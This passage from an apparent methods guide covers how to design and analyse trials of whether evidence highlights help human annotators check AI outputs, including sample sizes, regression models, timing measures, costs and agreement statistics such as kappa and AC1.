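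Annotators can spot a planted error if it is vaguer or longer than the correct answers, so Irons and colleagues edited their invented answers to match the correct ones in format and detail. The selector also has to run again on the altered output. Otherwise, highlights left over from the original claim would point to the sentence that refutes the planted one, which might be far more helpful than anything the selector would find in practice.

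Planting errors lets researchers set the share of incorrect outputs. An even split yields the most judgements of errors for the money, but the share can reverse the overall result if highlights help on correct outputs and hurt on incorrect ones. For example, highlights might raise accuracy on correct outputs from 85% to 90% but lower it on incorrect outputs from 72% to 62%.

| Share of incorrect outputs | Overall accuracy, unassisted | Overall accuracy, with highlights |
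|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.5% | 76.0% |
| 20% | 82.4% | 84.4% |

The annotators behave identically in both rows, but highlights appear harmful in the first and helpful in the second. Reporting accuracy separately for correct and incorrect outputs fixes this, because readers can then reweight the two figures to match their own model's error rate. But reweighting can't correct for any effect the error rate has on how carefully annotators check. Annotators who reject every second output have reason to stay suspicious, while those who have just approved fifteen in a row may stop looking for errors. A trial with an even split of correct and incorrect outputs could therefore underestimate how often people accept errors in real use.

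The people who set the gold labels must work without the highlights under test. In the factory fire example, experts who relied on selector A's highlights would miss the sentence about the delay until June and label the claim correct. Annotators in the assisted arm would make the same mistake and be marked right, while an unassisted annotator who had found that sentence would be marked wrong. Jain and colleagues avoided this by taking the majority verdict of three raters from a separate pool trained in fact-checking.

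Highlights and gold labels can also share a source in a less obvious way. In *eTracer*'s user study, participants had to reject any sentence that some part of the source text contradicted. The same annotations determined both which sentences those were and where the red highlights appeared, so a participant could have scored 100% by rejecting every sentence with a red highlight. The researchers used these annotations deliberately, to test the display without the selector's mistakes, so the result is a best case. Even then, participants rejected only 51.9% of the contradicted sentences.

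### How many judgements

The sample size should follow from the smallest harm that would change the decision to use highlights. Suppose that unassisted annotators correctly reject 72% of incorrect outputs, and that a fall to 62% would be unacceptable. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, the number of independent judgements per arm is

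n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants are the normal-distribution values for the 5% two-sided risk and the 80% power. With 0.72 and 0.62, the formula gives about 343 judgements. Only judgements of incorrect outputs count towards this number, because a correct output cannot be falsely accepted.

However, judgements by one person are not independent. A careless annotator tends to be careless on every item, so ten judgements from one person provide less information than ten judgements from ten people. The intra-annotator correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's judgements are. If each annotator judges m incorrect outputs, researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten incorrect outputs each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the required sample rises to about 650 judgements, or 66 annotators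 per arm.

If 20% of the outputs are incorrect, each annotator has to judge 50 items to see ten incorrect ones. At 45 seconds an item, that takes nearly 40 minutes. With the 6% error rate that Ding and colleagues found, each would have to judge 167 items, which would take more than two hours.

Recruiting more people for shorter sessions reduces the total amount of work:

| Incorrect outputs per annotator | Design effect | Judgements of incorrect outputs per arm | Annotators per arm | Items per annotator (20% incorrect) | All judgements per arm |
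|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 481 | 97 | 25 | 2,425 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 652 | 66 | 50 | 3,300 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 995 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |

However, a 25-item session may be too short for annotators to start relying on highlights, if they do so only after seeing that the highlights are usually right.

A within-subjects design in which each annotator judges five incorrect outputs in each arm needs 62 people in total, against 132 for two separate arms. Because the same annotators supply both arms, the design effect for the comparison is roughly 1 − ρ, or 0.9 here. This assumes no carry-over and that highlights affect everyone equally. If highlights mislead some people much more than others, the trial needs more annotators.

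Many published trials are too small to show whether highlights do harm. When the source contradicted a sentence, *eTracer*'s participants judged it correctly 27.9% of the time without highlights and 23.4% with only green (supporting) highlights. The green highlights may have led people to overlook the contradiction, but the difference was not significant (p = .135). By the formula above, detecting a difference of that size takes about 1,470 independent judgements per arm, and the study had 200. It was designed to detect only large effects, such as the rise to 51.9% when red highlights were added.

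A non-significant result does not show that highlighted evidence is harmless. *HANSEL* (2026) tested whether interactive evidence caused over-reliance or confusion by comparing how accurately people checked a web agent's answers with and without it. Accuracy was 82.1% with the evidence and 75.0% without (p = .29). Given the margin of error, and taking 75% as the baseline, this result is compatible with an assisted accuracy anywhere from about 62% to 96%. The accuracy figures also pool correct and incorrect answers, so they could hide over-reliance on the incorrect ones.

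To show that highlights do no harm, researchers have to name the largest loss they would tolerate and collect enough data to rule it out. If highlights really make no difference, ruling out a five-point loss from 72% takes about 1,270 independent judgements per arm, nearly four times as many as detecting a ten-point fall.

### The statistical model

A mixed-effects logistic regression can analyse all the judgements together while allowing for differences between people and between items. For each judgement, it estimates the log-odds of a right verdict, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

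log-odds(right verdict) = β₀ + β₁H + β₂W + β₃(H × W) + u + v

H is 1 if the annotator had highlights and 0 if not. W is 1 if the output was incorrect and 0 if it was correct. The random intercept u is higher for better annotators, and the random intercept v is higher for easier items. Both vary around zero, and the regression estimates how much each one varies.

The coefficient β₁ is the effect of highlights on correct outputs, β₁ + β₃ is their effect on incorrect ones, and the interaction, β₃, is the difference between the two effects. In the earlier example, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% on correct outputs and fell from 72% to 62% on incorrect ones. For an average annotator and item, β₁ is then about 0.46 and β₃ about −0.92, so the effect on incorrect outputs is about −0.46.

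A negative interaction (β₃) is a warning sign of over-reliance but does not establish it, because β₃ would also be negative if highlights helped a lot on correct outputs and only a little on incorrect ones. Over-reliance also requires β₁ + β₃, the effect of highlights on incorrect outputs, to be below zero. The simplest way to test this is to recode W so that incorrect outputs are 0, which makes the coefficient for H equal to that effect.

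Treating the judgements as independent barely changes the estimated difference but makes it look more certain than it is. With a design effect of 1.9, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time will give them about 15% of the time. The planned sample will also be too small. With 343 judgements per arm, ten from each annotator, a team has about a 53% chance, rather than the intended 80%, of detecting the fall to 62%.

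Each item needs its own intercept because items can differ even more than people do. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) found a wide spread between cases, although its judges were language models. The judges decided 60 cases with no explanation, a real explanation or a placebo, and were right 45.0%, 47.9% and 45.8% of the time, with no significant difference. The case intercepts had a standard deviation of 2.40. A judge with a 50% chance of being right on one case would therefore have a 92% or 8% chance on a case one standard deviation easier or harder. With so much variation, a result from a handful of items may reflect those items more than the effect of highlights. Reducing that risk takes more items rather than more annotators.

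How much highlights help may also vary by annotator or item. Where the data allow it, the regression should include random slopes, which let the effect of H vary as the intercepts do. When there are very few items, researchers can instead give each one a fixed coefficient, as *HANSEL* did with its eight tasks, but the conclusion then applies only to those items.

### Threats to validity

Random assignment makes the arms comparable only if people stay in them. Unequal take-up put this in doubt in the long-page experiment by Ramírez and colleagues. One remedy is to give everyone the same few unassisted items first and assign the arms afterwards, when the least committed people have left. Those items also measure each person's skill. Whatever the remedy, a report should state how many people were assigned to each arm, how many started and how many finished.

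Excluding people who ignored the aid can undo the randomisation in the same way. In the trial by Irons and colleagues, participants had to click to see the supporting information. The researchers discarded an article if someone in the full-text arm never opened it, or if someone in the other arms opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. They dropped and replaced anyone who lost two or more articles to these and similar rules. The stricter rule applied only to the two arms with short aids and may have left more conscientious people there, though it is reasonable to want data from people who did the task. People also ignore aids in real use. The main analysis should therefore keep everyone in their assigned arm, with results for those who used the aid reported second.

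Attention checks are safer if they are identical in every arm and unrelated to the highlights. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) twice asked participants to recall their answer to the latest claim, and rejected only those who failed both times. They also told participants not to search the internet. Any trial on a crowdsourcing platform needs a similar rule against chatbots, because an annotator who pastes the source into one is no longer working unassisted.

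Exclusion rules should be set before anyone sees the data. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) recruited 129 students, plotted their completion times after the experiment and excluded four who had been unusually fast or slow. Excluding four people is unlikely to have changed the outcome, but when the difference between arms is smaller, a cut-off chosen afterwards can change which arm performs better.

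Each additional arm adds a chance of a false positive. With nine independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 37%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction limits this risk by testing the smallest of k p-values against 0.05 ÷ k, the next against 0.05 ÷ (k − 1), and so on until one fails. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance with a baseline, and the one significant gain in overall accuracy (p = .023) would not pass this test. Researchers who plan several comparisons need a larger sample from the start. With three comparisons, a strict threshold of 5% ÷ 3 raises the sample needed in the example from 343 judgements to about 458.

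Finally, the people in the trial may not resemble those who will use the tool. Irons and colleagues note that their participants came from the general public and had little stake in the quality of the data, whereas professional curators know how their documents are organised. A professional who can already find the right table in seconds will save less time with highlights. A trial on crowd workers can't establish whether professionals are also harder to mislead. If only a dozen experts are available, a within-subjects design uses them most efficiently, but it will still detect only large effects.

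### What to fix before collecting data

Researchers should write down the following before the first judgement, preferably in a public registry, as *eTracer* did with its hypotheses and its main comparison:

- the one comparison and one outcome that will decide the question, such as accuracy on incorrect outputs with real highlights and with none
- the smallest fall in accuracy that would rule out using highlights, and the sample size that follows from it, with the intra-annotator correlation taken from a pilot
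- the final outputs, highlights and gold labels, with a record of who set the labels and what they could see
- the share of incorrect outputs, and which errors are natural and which are planted
- the assignment of annotators, items and whole documents to arms, and the order in which each group works
- the regression formula, including the random effects, and the correction for multiple comparisons
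- the rules for excluding people and judgements, the same for every arm
- the point at which data collection stops, whatever the results look like by then

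## Measuring the time saved

Trials of highlighting differ in when they start and stop timing, how they filter the recorded times, and which kind of average they report. Each of these choices can change the measured saving, and some can produce an apparent saving when nobody has worked faster.

### When the clock runs

Timing for each claim should start when the claim and the source are both on screen and stop at the final verdict. If the tool computes its highlights on request, the total should include the wait, because it adds to the time the project spends on checking. The total should exclude time spent on confidence ratings unless the finished tool will ask for them too.

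Time per item is harder to measure when a page shows several items. Ramírez and colleagues, who put three or six documents on a page, timed each decision from the previous click on an answer button, or from page load for the first. This method assigns all the reading since the last click to the next answer. If someone reads three abstracts for 20 seconds each and then answers all three, the recorded times will be about 60, 1 and 1 seconds. The mean is still about right, but the median drops from 20 seconds to 1. If highlights change the order in which people read and answer, the medians of the two arms can differ for that reason alone, a problem that timing whole pages avoids.

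When people check several claims against the same source, the time spent reading it is spread across those claims. In the trial by Irons and colleagues, each article came with five answers to check, so people who had the full PDF could read it once and rely on memory for some of the answers. With one answer per article, checking with the full PDF would probably have looked slower.

The analysis also needs a rule for idle time. Sarti and colleagues removed pauses of more than five minutes between logged actions, and their findings were the same without this filter. A stricter filter could bias the comparison, because someone reading a long page without touching the mouse looks idle more often than someone clicking between highlights. A threshold of 30 seconds might therefore delete more real reading time from the unassisted arm and make the measured saving smaller. Repeating the analysis with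 two or three thresholds would help check for this.

Time limits also tend to shrink the measured saving. The HoT trial allowed two minutes per answer and the PageGuide trial allowed three. If a check takes 200 seconds without highlights and 110 with them, a two-minute limit cuts the measured saving from 90 seconds to 10. The limit may also force the annotator without highlights to guess. A report should give the share of judgements in each arm that reached the limit.

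### Means, medians and log times

Checking times are skewed, with most short, a few very long, and none below zero. A small invented example shows how much the choice of average matters for such data.

| | Five checking times (seconds) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 30, 40, 50, 60, 320 | 100 | 50 | 65 |
| With highlights | 20, 30, 35, 45, 370 | 100 | 35 | 51 |
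| Saving | | 0% | 30% | 21% |

The geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the times, converted back to seconds. It uses every observation but gives extreme ones less weight. The median and the geometric mean both describe a typical check, and most checks in this example got faster. A budget depends on the arithmetic mean, because multiplying it by the number of checks gives the total time, which hasn't changed here.

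*Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski et al., 2019) tested RobotReviewer, a program that rates how prone a clinical trial is to bias and highlights the text behind each rating. Each of 41 volunteers, most of them experienced reviewers, assessed two trial reports with the program's suggestions and two without. The mean time was 755 seconds with suggestions and 824 without, a saving of 8%. The researchers also modeled the log of the times and estimated a saving of 25%. The standard deviation of the assisted times was 868 seconds, more than their mean, which suggests that a few assessments took extremely long.

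A model of log times has the same structure as the accuracy regression in the previous section:

ln(time) = β₀ + β₁H + u + v + ε

H is again 1 with highlights and 0 without, u and v allow for slow annotators and slow items, and ε is the variation left over. Highlights multiply the typical time by exp(β₁), so the saving and its 95% confidence interval are

saving = 100 × [1 − exp(β₁)] %

interval = 100 × [1 − exp(β₁ ± 1.96 × SE)] %

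where SE is the standard error of β₁. In the RobotReviewer trial β₁ was about −0.29 and its standard error about 0.10, which gives a saving of 25% with an interval from 8% to 38%. The main model allowed for differences between people but not between articles. Adding the difficulty and order of the articles afterwards made no important difference.

For a budget, the ratio of the two means, R = m₁ ÷ m₀, replaces exp(β₁). With standard deviations s₁ and s₀ and n₁ and n₀ independent judgements in the assisted and unassisted arms, the standard error of ln R is approximately

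SE = √[(s₁ ÷ m₁)² ÷ n₁ + (s₀ ÷ m₀)² ÷ n₀]

and the interval is 100 × [1 − R × exp(±1.96 × SE)] %. Applied to the RobotReviewer means, this gives a saving of 8%, with an interval that runs from 33% saved to 25% lost. The calculation ignores the fact that the same people worked in both arms, so the true interval is probably narrower. Even so, the trial is good evidence that a typical assessment got faster and weak evidence about the total hours. When annotators judge many items each, a bootstrap that resamples whole annotators gives a more trustworthy interval.

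Sarti and colleagues used a negative binomial mixed model, which also handles skew but estimates a ratio of means instead of a ratio of typical times. The model explained 93% of the variance in editing times with random effects for translator and segment, and 41% without them.

### The savings found so far

The main published comparisons, with the savings calculated from the averages each one reports, are these:

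| Study | Task | Annotators | Baseline | Seconds, unassisted to assisted | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kryściński and colleagues | Checking a summary sentence against a news article | Crowd workers, three per claim | Same text, no highlights | 224.89 to 178.34 (mean) | 21% |
| Ramírez and colleagues, longer pages | Classifying long abstracts | 76 crowd workers | Same text, no highlights | 23.43 to 13.09 (median) | 44% |
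| Ramírez and colleagues, more pages | Classifying long abstracts | 179 crowd workers | Same text, no highlights | 31.45 to 20.65 (median) | 34% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, HoT | Checking answers to maths and reading questions | 63 students | Same answers, no highlights | 62.38 to 47.26 (mean) | 24% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, PageGuide | Checking a web agent's answers | 92 students | Extension with highlights off | 73 to 67 (mean) | 8% |
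| Irons and colleagues | Checking facts extracted from articles | 108 members of the public | Full PDF, against three retrieved passages | 45.8 to 33.0 (mean, right verdicts only) | 28% |
| Soboczenski and colleagues | Rating bias in trial reports | 41 volunteer reviewers | Blank form | 824 to 755 (mean) | 8% |

Kryściński and colleagues report averages without any measure of spread, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval for the 21%. PageGuide's mixed model estimates a saving of 5.6 seconds with a standard error of 1.8, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 3% to 13% of the unassisted time. But PageGuide reports an unassisted time of 73 seconds overall, 77 seconds for single-page tasks and 80 seconds for multi-step tasks. No average of 77 and 80 can be 73, so the overall and separate figures must come from different calculations.

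The seven savings average 24%, but that figure doesn't describe any one tool or task. It mixes medians with means, and tools that only mark text with one that also suggests a verdict. The baselines also differ. Irons and colleagues compared three short passages with an entire article, so their 28% includes the time saved by removing the rest of the article.

The time saved should also depend on how much of the task is searching. If searching takes a share s of the total time and highlights remove a fraction f of the search time, they save about s × f of the total. Highlights that halve search time would save 30% on a long report where searching takes 60% of the total, but only 10% on a short article where it takes 20%. Even perfect highlights can't save more than s unless annotators also judge faster, which may mean that they are judging less carefully.

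Even results for one program can be too different to combine. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*, a survey of automation studies, reports that RobotReviewer saved 69 seconds per trial report in the study by Soboczenski and colleagues and 4,845 seconds per report in another study. The larger figure comes from comparing people rating seven kinds of bias with the program rating four. The average of the two, about 41 minutes, would mislead anyone planning either kind of work.

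### Correct and incorrect outputs

Accepting an incorrect output can be quick, because the annotator stops searching as soon as the claim looks right. Suppose that annotators take 60 seconds to reject an incorrect output and 40 seconds to accept one, with or without highlights. If highlights raise the false acceptance rate from 28% to 38%, the mean time on incorrect outputs falls from 54.4 to 52.4 seconds. Researchers would measure a time saving of almost 4%, although it comes entirely from extra mistakes.

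Some of the 24% time saving in HoT may have arisen in this way. Readers' accuracy in judging incorrect answers fell from 72% to 55% with highlights, and the published times combine correct and incorrect answers.

Irons and colleagues timed only right verdicts, which removes this effect. In the invented example, both arms would come out at 60 seconds. But each arm gets a different set of items right, so this rule compares the arms on different items. It also leaves out time that a project has to pay for. It is safer to report four timings for each arm, covering right and wrong verdicts on correct outputs and right and wrong verdicts on incorrect ones, with the number of judgements behind each.

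As with accuracy, if a study reports times separately for correct and incorrect answers, readers can reweight them to match their own model's error rate. PageGuide cut the time on correct answers from 82 to 71 seconds, but the time on incorrect answers was almost unchanged, going from 76 to 77 seconds. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the saving is about 6%. If only 6% of answers were incorrect, it would be about 13%, assuming that people worked in the same way when errors were rare. So a trial with an even split can underestimate the time that highlights save in ordinary use.

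### Trials with professional annotators

Savings matter most where annotators are expensive, but trials with professionals have rarely tested highlights alone. In the RobotReviewer trial, the program highlighted text and also suggested verdicts. Reviewers kept 301 of 328 suggested verdicts (91%) and left 202 of the highlights (62%) untouched. They also had to mark the text that justified each verdict, which the program had already done in the assisted condition. Some of the time saved must therefore come from less clerical work, and a project that only collects verdicts wouldn't save that time.

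*Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022) reports a later trial of RobotReviewer in working review teams. For each of 145 studies, one of two reviewers, chosen at random, got a form that the program had filled in. The estimated saving was 1.40 minutes (84 seconds) per assessment, close to the 69 seconds in the earlier trial. But the confidence interval ran from 5.20 minutes saved to 2.41 minutes lost, partly because only 7 of the 15 teams finished. Accuracy was 88.8% with the program and 90.2% without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Together, the two trials suggest that a small saving is likely, but they don't prove that it occurs in ordinary working conditions.

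Sarti and colleagues did isolate highlights, although their professionals corrected machine translations instead of giving verdicts. Twenty-four translators worked on the same 64 documents, half of them into Italian and half into Dutch. Within each language, three people had no highlights and three had each of the following kinds:

- errors predicted by a model trained on human error annotations
- words about which the translation model was uncertain
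- words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed, as a best case

To balance the groups, the researchers ranked everyone by speed on a practice task and then randomly assigned people from the fast, average and slow tiers. None of the highlights, not even the best-case ones, made people consistently faster. People who were fast in the practice task stayed fast whatever they saw. In the mixed model, the gain in speed was significant for Italian and almost zero for Dutch, and editing times rose with the share of text highlighted.

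The subject matter may explain part of these mixed results. The translators later edited other documents without highlights. Compared with that session, two-thirds of those who had used highlights were up to twice as slow with them on biomedical texts, and two-thirds were up to three times as fast with them on social media posts. Practice and document difficulty could account for some of the difference, because the session without highlights always came last and used different documents. Each group also had only three people, so one unusual translator can change a result. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that better highlights will automatically save professionals time.

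More recent trials with experts mostly test complete AI drafts. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025), experts extracting data from clinical trial publications took 83.3 seconds per item with a specialised model's help and 113.9 without it, a saving of 27%. Their accuracy was also higher with help, at 0.85 compared with 0.80. The experts timed themselves, which is a weak method because people can round their times or forget a break. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) gave 13 clinical research coordinators one trial protocol with an empty spreadsheet and another with a spreadsheet prefilled by AI. The prefilled spreadsheet saved 47 minutes by the mean (28%) and 60 minutes by the median (40%). Both results include the time spent writing answers, so they don't isolate the effect of highlighting.

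Some medical studies use highlighting without testing whether it saves time. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians judged whether cited documents supported a model's answers, and the researchers highlighted relevant sentences partly to limit the reading. The model that chose the sentences had no information about which answer was being checked, which is a good safeguard, but the procedure had no version without highlights. *CARE* (2026) tested a tool that flags important sentences missing from a medical summary. The three clinicians who took part were all co-authors, and the main outcome was how many omissions they covered. The researchers recorded review time, but results from three co-authors can't show whether such a tool saves time for clinicians in general.

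### Quoted and paraphrased output

The wording of a model's answer can affect checking time as much as highlights do. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) measured "time to verify", the time a person takes to decide whether the cited passages support everything in a sentence. Thirty-one screened crowd workers checked seven systems' answers to 480 questions. The answers ranged from lists of source extracts to free summaries, and no worker checked more than one answer to the same question.

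Dividing each worker's times by that worker's average for sentences built from direct quotations kept slow readers from distorting the comparison. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer than quoted ones. GPT-4 made the paraphrases by rewriting the quoted answers, and they cited the same sources, so the difference comes mostly from the wording. Readers have to make sure that neither kind of sentence takes the source out of context, but for a paraphrase they also have to compare the meanings. Replacing the paraphrases with quotations would save about 29% of the time (1 − 1 ÷ 1.4), which is more than most of the savings in the table above.

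When GPT-4 wrote freely and a separate program added citations afterwards, annotators took up to three times as long to verify a sentence as they took for a quoted one. The difference in wording can't explain all of the extra time, because the freely written sentences also had more citations, 3.14 on average compared with 1.19 for quoted ones. Those citations fully supported only 43% of the sentences, and an annotator has to read every citation before concluding that none of them supports a claim.

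Readers, however, found answers that relied on quotation less useful than more freely written ones, especially for questions that required combining facts. When asked whether two films had directors from the same country, the quoting system produced four sentences about the films and the directors without answering the question, while a freer version began with "No". A project that checks existing outputs can't change their wording, but a comparison of checking times for two models should account for how much each one quotes.

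### From time to money

If the 21% time saving that Kryściński and colleagues found holds, the same budget buys about 26% more judgements. At the $10 an hour they aimed to pay, a judgement costs 62.5 cents without highlights and 49.5 cents with them. A project saves those 13 cents only if it pays by the hour or lowers its price per judgement. Ramírez and colleagues paid a fixed 2 or 5 cents a judgement, so their faster annotators earned more per hour.

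The cost of the spans has to come out of this. For one claim,

net saving = k × w × (T₀ − T₁) ÷ 3600 − g − c

where k is the number of annotators who judge the claim, w is their hourly pay, T₀ and T₁ are the mean times in seconds without and with highlights, g is the cost of generating the spans and c the cost of checking them. The project pays g and c once per claim, however many people see the spans. With three annotators, the time saved is worth 39 cents. If someone on the same pay spends 45 seconds checking the spans first, that costs 12.5 cents and leaves about 26 cents for generating them. With one annotator, the check uses up almost the entire saving.

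Software can do part of the checking. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used simple text matching to confirm that a model's quotations appeared word for word in clinical guidelines. It then used model judges, validated against people, to decide whether the quotations fully supported each claim. The best systems gave exact, sufficient quotations for about 75% of claims. A poor quotation makes a check slower than having no quotation, because the annotator reads it and then has to search anyway. If, for example, a good quotation cuts a 60-second check to 42 seconds and a poor one adds 10 seconds, the average check takes 49 seconds when 75% of quotations are good. The saving is then 18%, compared with 30% if every quotation were good.

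At the same pay and speeds, running the previous section's trial of 3,300 judgements per arm to test whether highlights are safe would cost about $3,700 in annotators' time. At a saving of 13 cents per judgement, a project would need about 28,600 further judgements to recover that.

A project that skips the trial risks losing money to errors its annotators miss. The highlights save about $13 per 100 judgements, before the cost of the spans. If 20 of those 100 outputs are incorrect and false acceptance rises from 28% to 38%, annotators will miss two more errors. Ignoring any benefit on correct outputs, the highlights then lose money if each missed error costs more than about $6.50.

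## Measuring agreement, and telling shared accuracy from shared anchoring

Few projects can check every verdict against a gold label, so most report how often annotators agree and treat high agreement as a sign that the verdicts are sound. But every annotator in the assisted arm sees the same highlights, so agreement can rise either because more annotators are right or because they share the selector's mistakes.

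### From raw agreement to kappa

Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators, corrects their raw agreement (the share of claims on which they give the same verdict) for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement the same two people would reach if they handed out their verdicts at random, each in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose that Ana and Ben judge the same 100 claims:

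| | Ben: correct | Ben: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: correct | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Ana: incorrect | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 70 claims. By chance, both would say "correct" on 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of the claims and "incorrect" on 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%, so Pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

Fleiss' kappa extends this to more annotators by averaging agreement over all pairs and pooling everyone's verdicts to estimate chance agreement. With three annotators and two possible verdicts, the verdicts on a claim are either unanimous or split two to one. If both verdicts are equally common overall and U is the share of claims with unanimous verdicts, Fleiss' kappa is (4U − 1) ÷ 3. Random verdicts are unanimous a quarter of the time, which gives a kappa of zero.

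Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022), a study of euphemisms, gives the formula as α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Its annotators agreed 71.74% of the time, with an alpha of 0.415. Alpha works for any number of annotators, allows for missing verdicts and can count a small difference on a rating scale as a small disagreement. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) used it for Czech news claims because the project had more than two annotators and not all of them labelled every claim. When nobody skips a claim and the labels are unordered categories, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical.

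### When one verdict is rare

The same raw agreement can give very different kappas. In every row of the table below, two annotators agree on 90% of claims, and only the share they call correct changes. In the last row that share is 94%, which is what careful annotators would produce at the 6% error rate that Ding and colleagues found.

| Share of "correct" verdicts | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
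|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 94% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa that assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates. Researchers often report it alongside a low kappa. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts judged whether individual points in peer reviews were correct. On points written by human reviewers, they agreed 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. On points written by AI, raw agreement was only slightly higher, at 87.6%, but kappa was 0.47.

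AC1 can overstate agreement when annotators are looking for rare errors. Two annotators who each reject a random 6% of claims without reading them would agree on about 89% of them. Their kappa would be 0 and their AC1 about 0.87.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that two annotators looked for ambiguous questions in a set of 400. They agreed on 393, with an AC1 of 0.982 and a kappa of 0.453. The researchers attribute the low kappa to its known instability when one label is very rare. But if the annotators labeled each question either ambiguous or not, these figures imply that both flagged the same three questions and only one annotator flagged each of seven others. Kappa is low because they mostly disagreed about which questions were ambiguous. This disagreement hardly matters if the aim is to show that ambiguity is rare, but it matters in a checking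 project because the aim is to find the rare cases.

A coefficient can also be low when annotators' ratings are close. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports an alpha of −0.043 for ratings of how coherent a model's justifications were, although 92% of the paired ratings were within one point of each other on a ten-point scale. Nearly all the justifications got similar scores, so there was very little real variation for the annotators to agree on.

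For a trial of highlights, this means comparing kappas only between arms that judged the same claims. Even then, if highlights lead people to accept more claims, the mix of verdicts changes, which changes kappa. Reporting each arm's full table of verdicts, like the one for Ana and Ben, lets readers see whether this has happened.

### The FactCCX experiment

Kryściński and colleagues wanted to show that the highlights from FactCCX help people check summaries. They had labelled their test claims themselves, because crowd workers agreed too little to be reliable. They cite an earlier study in which agreement on this task reached a kappa of 0.75 only with 12 annotations per claim. For the highlight experiments, they took 100 of their test claims, half correct and half incorrect, and had three crowd workers judge each one.

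They first showed annotators the highlights, told them to treat these only as suggestions, and asked whether the highlights had helped. Annotators rated the article highlights helpful in 79.21% of cases and somewhat helpful in another 12.54%. For the highlights in the claim, the figures were 64.44% and 16.89%.

These ratings are weak evidence of whether the highlights led to better verdicts. Among annotators who reached the right verdict, 77.73% found the article highlights helpful, a slightly smaller share than in the whole group. Those who reached the wrong verdict must therefore have been at least as likely to find them helpful.

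The researchers worried that seeing the highlights had biased annotators' opinion of them, so they ran the task again with the highlights hidden and asked annotators to mark the relevant text themselves. The annotator's span contained the model's entire span 65.33% of the time in the article and 65.66% of the time in the claim, with word-level F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.67 respectively. When annotators reached the right verdict, those rates rose to 74.87% and 80.54%. This is decent evidence that the model often found the right place, though about a third of its spans included text that an unaided reader had left out.

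Kryściński and colleagues ran two annotation tasks in parallel, one with highlights and one without. With highlights, annotators were faster, and Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.1571 to 0.2526. The researchers report this as a 38% increase, but they seem to have divided by the kappa with highlights. Relative to the kappa without highlights, the increase is 61% (0.0955 ÷ 0.1571). Neither percentage means much, because a kappa close to zero can double with very little change in behaviour. If annotators used both verdicts equally often, they were unanimous on about 37 of 100 claims without highlights and 44 with them.

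Seven extra unanimous claims could easily be due to chance. When three annotators agree only by chance and use both verdicts equally, the standard error of kappa for N claims is √(1 ÷ 3N), or 0.058 for 100 claims. The difference between two such kappas has a standard error of 0.082, so the observed rise is about 1.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Reliably detecting a rise this large would take at least 570 claims in each arm.

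The researchers also didn't compare accuracy between the arms, although they had gold labels for all 100 claims. The percentages in the helpfulness survey are consistent with 303 ratings, 229 of them from annotators who reached the right verdict, which would put accuracy with highlights at about 76%. The paper gives no figure for unassisted accuracy.

The version published in 2020 repeats both kappas and the 38%, and still doesn't report accuracy for each arm. It adds a test of FactCCX on one-sentence summaries that paraphrase their sources more heavily. FactCCX's own accuracy on these was 53.05%, against 50% for guessing and 72.88% on summaries like those in the experiment. Its highlights may well be worse on heavily paraphrased text too, but the trials with annotators didn't include such text.

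### The same kappa with different accuracy

A simple model shows why the missing accuracy figures matter. Suppose half of all claims are correct and each annotator is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Kappa is then 0.25, about the level FactCCX's annotators reached with highlights.

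Now suppose all annotators see the same suggestion for each claim, and it is also right 75% of the time. Each annotator follows it with probability 0.4 and otherwise judges alone. Both members of a pair follow it 16% of the time, and in those cases they always agree. The rest of the time they agree with probability 0.625, as before. Raw agreement rises to 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.625 = 0.685, and kappa rises to 0.37.

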